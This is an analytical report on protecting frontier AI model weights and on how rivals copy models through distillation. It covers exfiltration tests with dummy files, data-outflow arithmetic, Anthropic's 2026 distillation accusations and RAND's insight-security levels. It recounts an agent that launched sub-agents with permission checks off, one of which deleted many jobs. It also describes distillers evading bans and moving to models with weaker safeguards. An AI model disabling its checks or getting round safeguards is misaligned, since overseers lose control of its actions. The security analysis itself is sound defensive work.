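If a spy agency stole a model and secretly used it for its own research, the developer would have to report the theft under the EU code, but probably not under SB 53, because nobody was hurt. The developer would first have to notice the theft. Google took more than 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and a reporting deadline would not have started until then.

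The EU's AI Office has the strongest inspection powers, and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The Act provides for access to a model through technical means, including its source code, but does not explicitly give the Office a right to enter a data centre and try to remove the weights, which would be the most direct test.

SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework. This gives the published framework some legal force, but only for the promises the company chose to include. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a promise under SB 53.

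### What a stronger test would measure

A company could test its defences by having people try to steal a dummy file. The file should be as large as a real model and stored under the same rules. It should contain random numbers, because a file full of zeros would shrink to almost nothing when compressed and be easy to send out. The staff who watch for attacks should not know when the test will happen.

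The testers should start from several positions, since each reveals something different:

- With an ordinary employee's account, they would test the defences against the basic insiders that ASL-3 covers.
- With an account that can request access to weights, they would test how much two-person approval achieves against the insiders it excludes.
- With control of a server that runs the model, they would test the limit on outbound data.
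- With physical access to a server at a cloud company, they would test the claim that divided Anthropic and its critic.

The company should record how much of the file got out, how long it took to notice, and how long it then took to stop the transfer. A limit on outbound data works only if the time to notice and respond is shorter than the time a thief needs:

time to notice + time to stop < size of the smallest useful copy ÷ data allowed out per day

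If a company lets 100 gigabytes of data out a day, a thief who could use that whole allowance would need almost 16 days to take Kimi K3's published files. If a copy compressed to a ninth of that size were still useful, the thief would need less than two days. A security team that takes a week to notice a theft would discover the slower one before it was complete, but the faster one only afterwards.

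Detection times from real incidents suggest that a week would be optimistic. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 had been able to use it for about two weeks before Anthropic shut them out, which it did within 90 minutes of learning about them. In a letter published by his office, the Texas congressman Greg Casar criticised Anthropic over incidents during tests of its models. The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither case involved stolen weights, and a transfer of terabytes might set off an alarm sooner. A test with a dummy file would show whether it does.

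Companies should also count the exceptions to their controls, which Anthropic's 2025 report did not do. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was exempt from logging gave an AI agent a task on a group of very sensitive machines. The agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out only because of the damage. Copying a file does no damage, so a theft through the same gap might have gone unnoticed.

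A useful count of exceptions would include how many are in force, how many apply to machines that hold weights, how old the oldest is and how many have an expiry date. A company could publish these figures in every risk report without revealing where the exceptions are. If the number in force kept rising, as the number of data transfer agents on the NSA's list did after Snowden, readers would know that the controls were weakening even while the list of controls stayed the same.

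## Copying a model's behaviour or methods instead of its weights

A rival may not need a model's weights. It can train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation, or learn how the developer's researchers built the model and use the same methods. Blocking USB ports does not stop distillation, and a cap on outbound data has to let customers' answers through. These controls also do little to stop employees from talking about their work.

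### What distillation copies

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and tasks, keeps the useful answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes Chinese companies using its Claude models in both ways.

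Distillation trains the student's own weights rather than copying the teacher's, and the student may have a different architecture and far fewer weights. It mainly learns the skills that the collected answers demonstrate. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice, and its article, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, says that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

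The teacher's safeguards are also unlikely to carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company's own research found that a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if few of the collected answers concern those subjects, because general reasoning ability improves performance on almost every task. Anthropic gives no figures, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation.

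A set of answers that is useful for training another model can be very small. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. If each answer had 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, the set would take up 20 megabytes. Kimi K3's published files are 78,000 times as large. A limit on outbound data low enough to stop such a project would make the model useless to ordinary customers.

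Outsiders have also recovered some of a model's weights through a public interface. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues essentially recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The attack did not recover the other layers, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

### The accusations of 2026

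In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts. Anthropic traced the requests using their internet addresses and other details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

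In June Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The September report covers part of the same period, so the two totals for Alibaba should not be added together. It gives these figures for five companies:

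| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

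The report also accuses SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company to collect them. It gives no totals for either.

These totals measure unauthorised use, and the amount of training data was probably smaller. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these answers for training, but does not say how many. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

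On 8 September, two days before Anthropic published its report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report, but the two sources are not fully independent, because Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities.

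China rejects the accusations. Its embassy called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of making groundless allegations and told it to stop, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

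Chinese officials took a milder line in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, and Anthropic and other leading companies use it on their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic also accuses the resellers of using stolen credit cards and passwords.

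### How much distillation explains

American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a US think tank, as calling theft by distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

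According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory also disputes DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because that figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research. They also cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million figure is poor evidence for either side because it was never meant to be the full cost.

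A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American answers and once without, and compare the results. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result. Counting exchanges cannot replace this test, because 5,000 well-chosen answers might improve a model more than a million repetitive ones.

Distillation may also leave a company dependent on the model it copies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according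 to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### What happens when a provider blocks distillation

Providers look for accounts that appear to be automated. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. The US advisory lists use without idle periods as a warning sign, along with new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

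Account bans and model safeguards have often moved the copying elsewhere. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. These measures may still have reduced distillation, since each switch takes time and money and Zhipu had to settle for an older Claude model, but Anthropic's figures don't show by how much.

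Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The US agencies suggest that providers vary their answers to suspected distillers, or secretly send those users' requests to a weaker model. Providers would have to be careful whom they suspected, because an honest customer with unusual habits could get worse answers without knowing why.

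Withholding a model from the public is more effective. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. The sealed network in the draft SL5 standard would exclude all outside customers, but few companies could afford to give up selling access to their best models.

### Why research insights are hard to contain

Distillation copies what a model can do. A rival could also try to learn the techniques and design knowledge behind the model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights" in a study RAND published in July 2026. Their broad definition includes new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and tricks that make a finished model run faster. The study drew on 20 experts and a workshop held in May 2025.

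The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six of the 44 are new:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- recruiting or questioning former employees
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- watching or listening from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals secrets.

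Most of the new entries involve people talking or being observed, which would be a very slow way to take weights. One page of text could cross the SL5 draft's 10-kilobit-per-second line in 2.4 seconds, while Kimi K3's weights would take 40 years. The workshop participants thought that even the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

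Insights are also spread across more places than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but a training method may be in code, design documents, presentations and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The company can delete a file from a departing employee's laptop, but the employee will still remember the method. An internal AI coding assistant that can read all the company's code might also reveal a technique to someone who isn't supposed to know it.

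RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know a complete method. The study sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the five classes of attacker that RAND used for weight security. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good ordinary security. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect insider threats, and separation between parts of the network. ISL4 and ISL5 can require isolated facilities and government-style vetting, and may need government help.

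Compartmentalisation slows research, because people who cannot discuss each other's work may repeat it or miss a useful connection. A company would also have to divide up its code and documents while still letting engineers use the techniques in its products. Each security level for insights also assumes suitable security for the weights, partly because someone who steals them can learn some of the methods from them.

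The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. RAND's five-point scores may look more precise than these judgements are, because the experts answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible and the researchers converted the combined answers into scores. A high score may mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed. The study does not estimate how often insights leak. Linwei Ding's theft from Google involved technical know-how, but a single prosecution is little evidence of how common such thefts are.

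### What each route is worth to a thief

| What the thief gets | Immediate use | What else the thief needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Running the model at full ability | Chips to run it | Until better models are easy to get |
| Answers for distillation | None until the thief has trained a student | A model to train, and chips to train and run it | Until the student falls behind; newer teachers can supply new answers |
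| A research insight | Usually none until the thief applies it to a model | Often chips, data and skilled engineers | Weeks to years, until others discover or improve on it |

Stolen weights are most useful to someone who wants a model now and cannot build one. A criminal gang that rented enough chips could run the stolen model straight away, but would have little use for a new training method. The gang might still benefit from distillation if a company distilled a powerful model and published the resulting model's weights.

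A large AI company might prefer an insight because it could apply the idea to every model it trains later. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to figures cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a company that learned a year of a competitor's unpublished improvements could reach the same performance with about a third of the computing power. A single insight would normally save much less, and the advantage would shrink as other researchers found the same ideas.

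Distillation gives a weaker result than stealing the weights, but a company can start with an ordinary subscription instead of breaking into a data centre. If the provider notices, the usual penalty so far has been a closed account.

### Whether stronger weight security pushes rivals to these routes

A company that cannot steal a model's weights might instead distil the model or hire its developer's researchers. None of the 2026 disclosures shows that this redirection has happened.

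The timing is weak evidence against redirection as the main cause. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface in 2024. Distillation was therefore under way before Anthropic announced its stricter protection for weights in May 2025, although OpenAI may already have had strong protection for its own weights in 2024.

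Distillation seems to have grown since. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in its February disclosure, and its September report attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. But American models also improved, which made their answers more valuable, and Anthropic strengthened the software it uses to detect distillation. US limits on chip exports gave Chinese companies another reason to save computing power. Any of these changes could have raised the numbers even if nobody had given up on stealing weights.

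A better test would compare two developers that have similar models and the same rules for customers, where only one strengthens its weight security. If attempts to steal that developer's weights then fell, and distillation of its model rose faster than distillation of the other's, a likely explanation would be that attackers had switched from theft to distillation. If distillation rose equally at both, something else would probably be responsible. The comparison would be difficult because companies tend to improve security when they release a stronger model, which also attracts more distillation. The developers would also have to detect failed attempts to steal weights, perhaps with bait files.

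Internal documents could provide more direct evidence. Anthropic reported why Zhipu's employees switched models, and a similar record of a company rejecting the theft of weights as too difficult and choosing distillation instead would show redirection in at least one case. However, many distillers may never have considered breaking into a data centre, and a spy agency that had considered it might not settle for a weaker imitation.

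Stronger weight security would still be useful even if every rival it stopped turned to distillation and the number of copying attempts stayed the same, because those rivals would get an imitation instead of the exact model. Restricting distillation can also push rivals towards stealing weights, as Anthropic expects, so a company that does so may need to strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.
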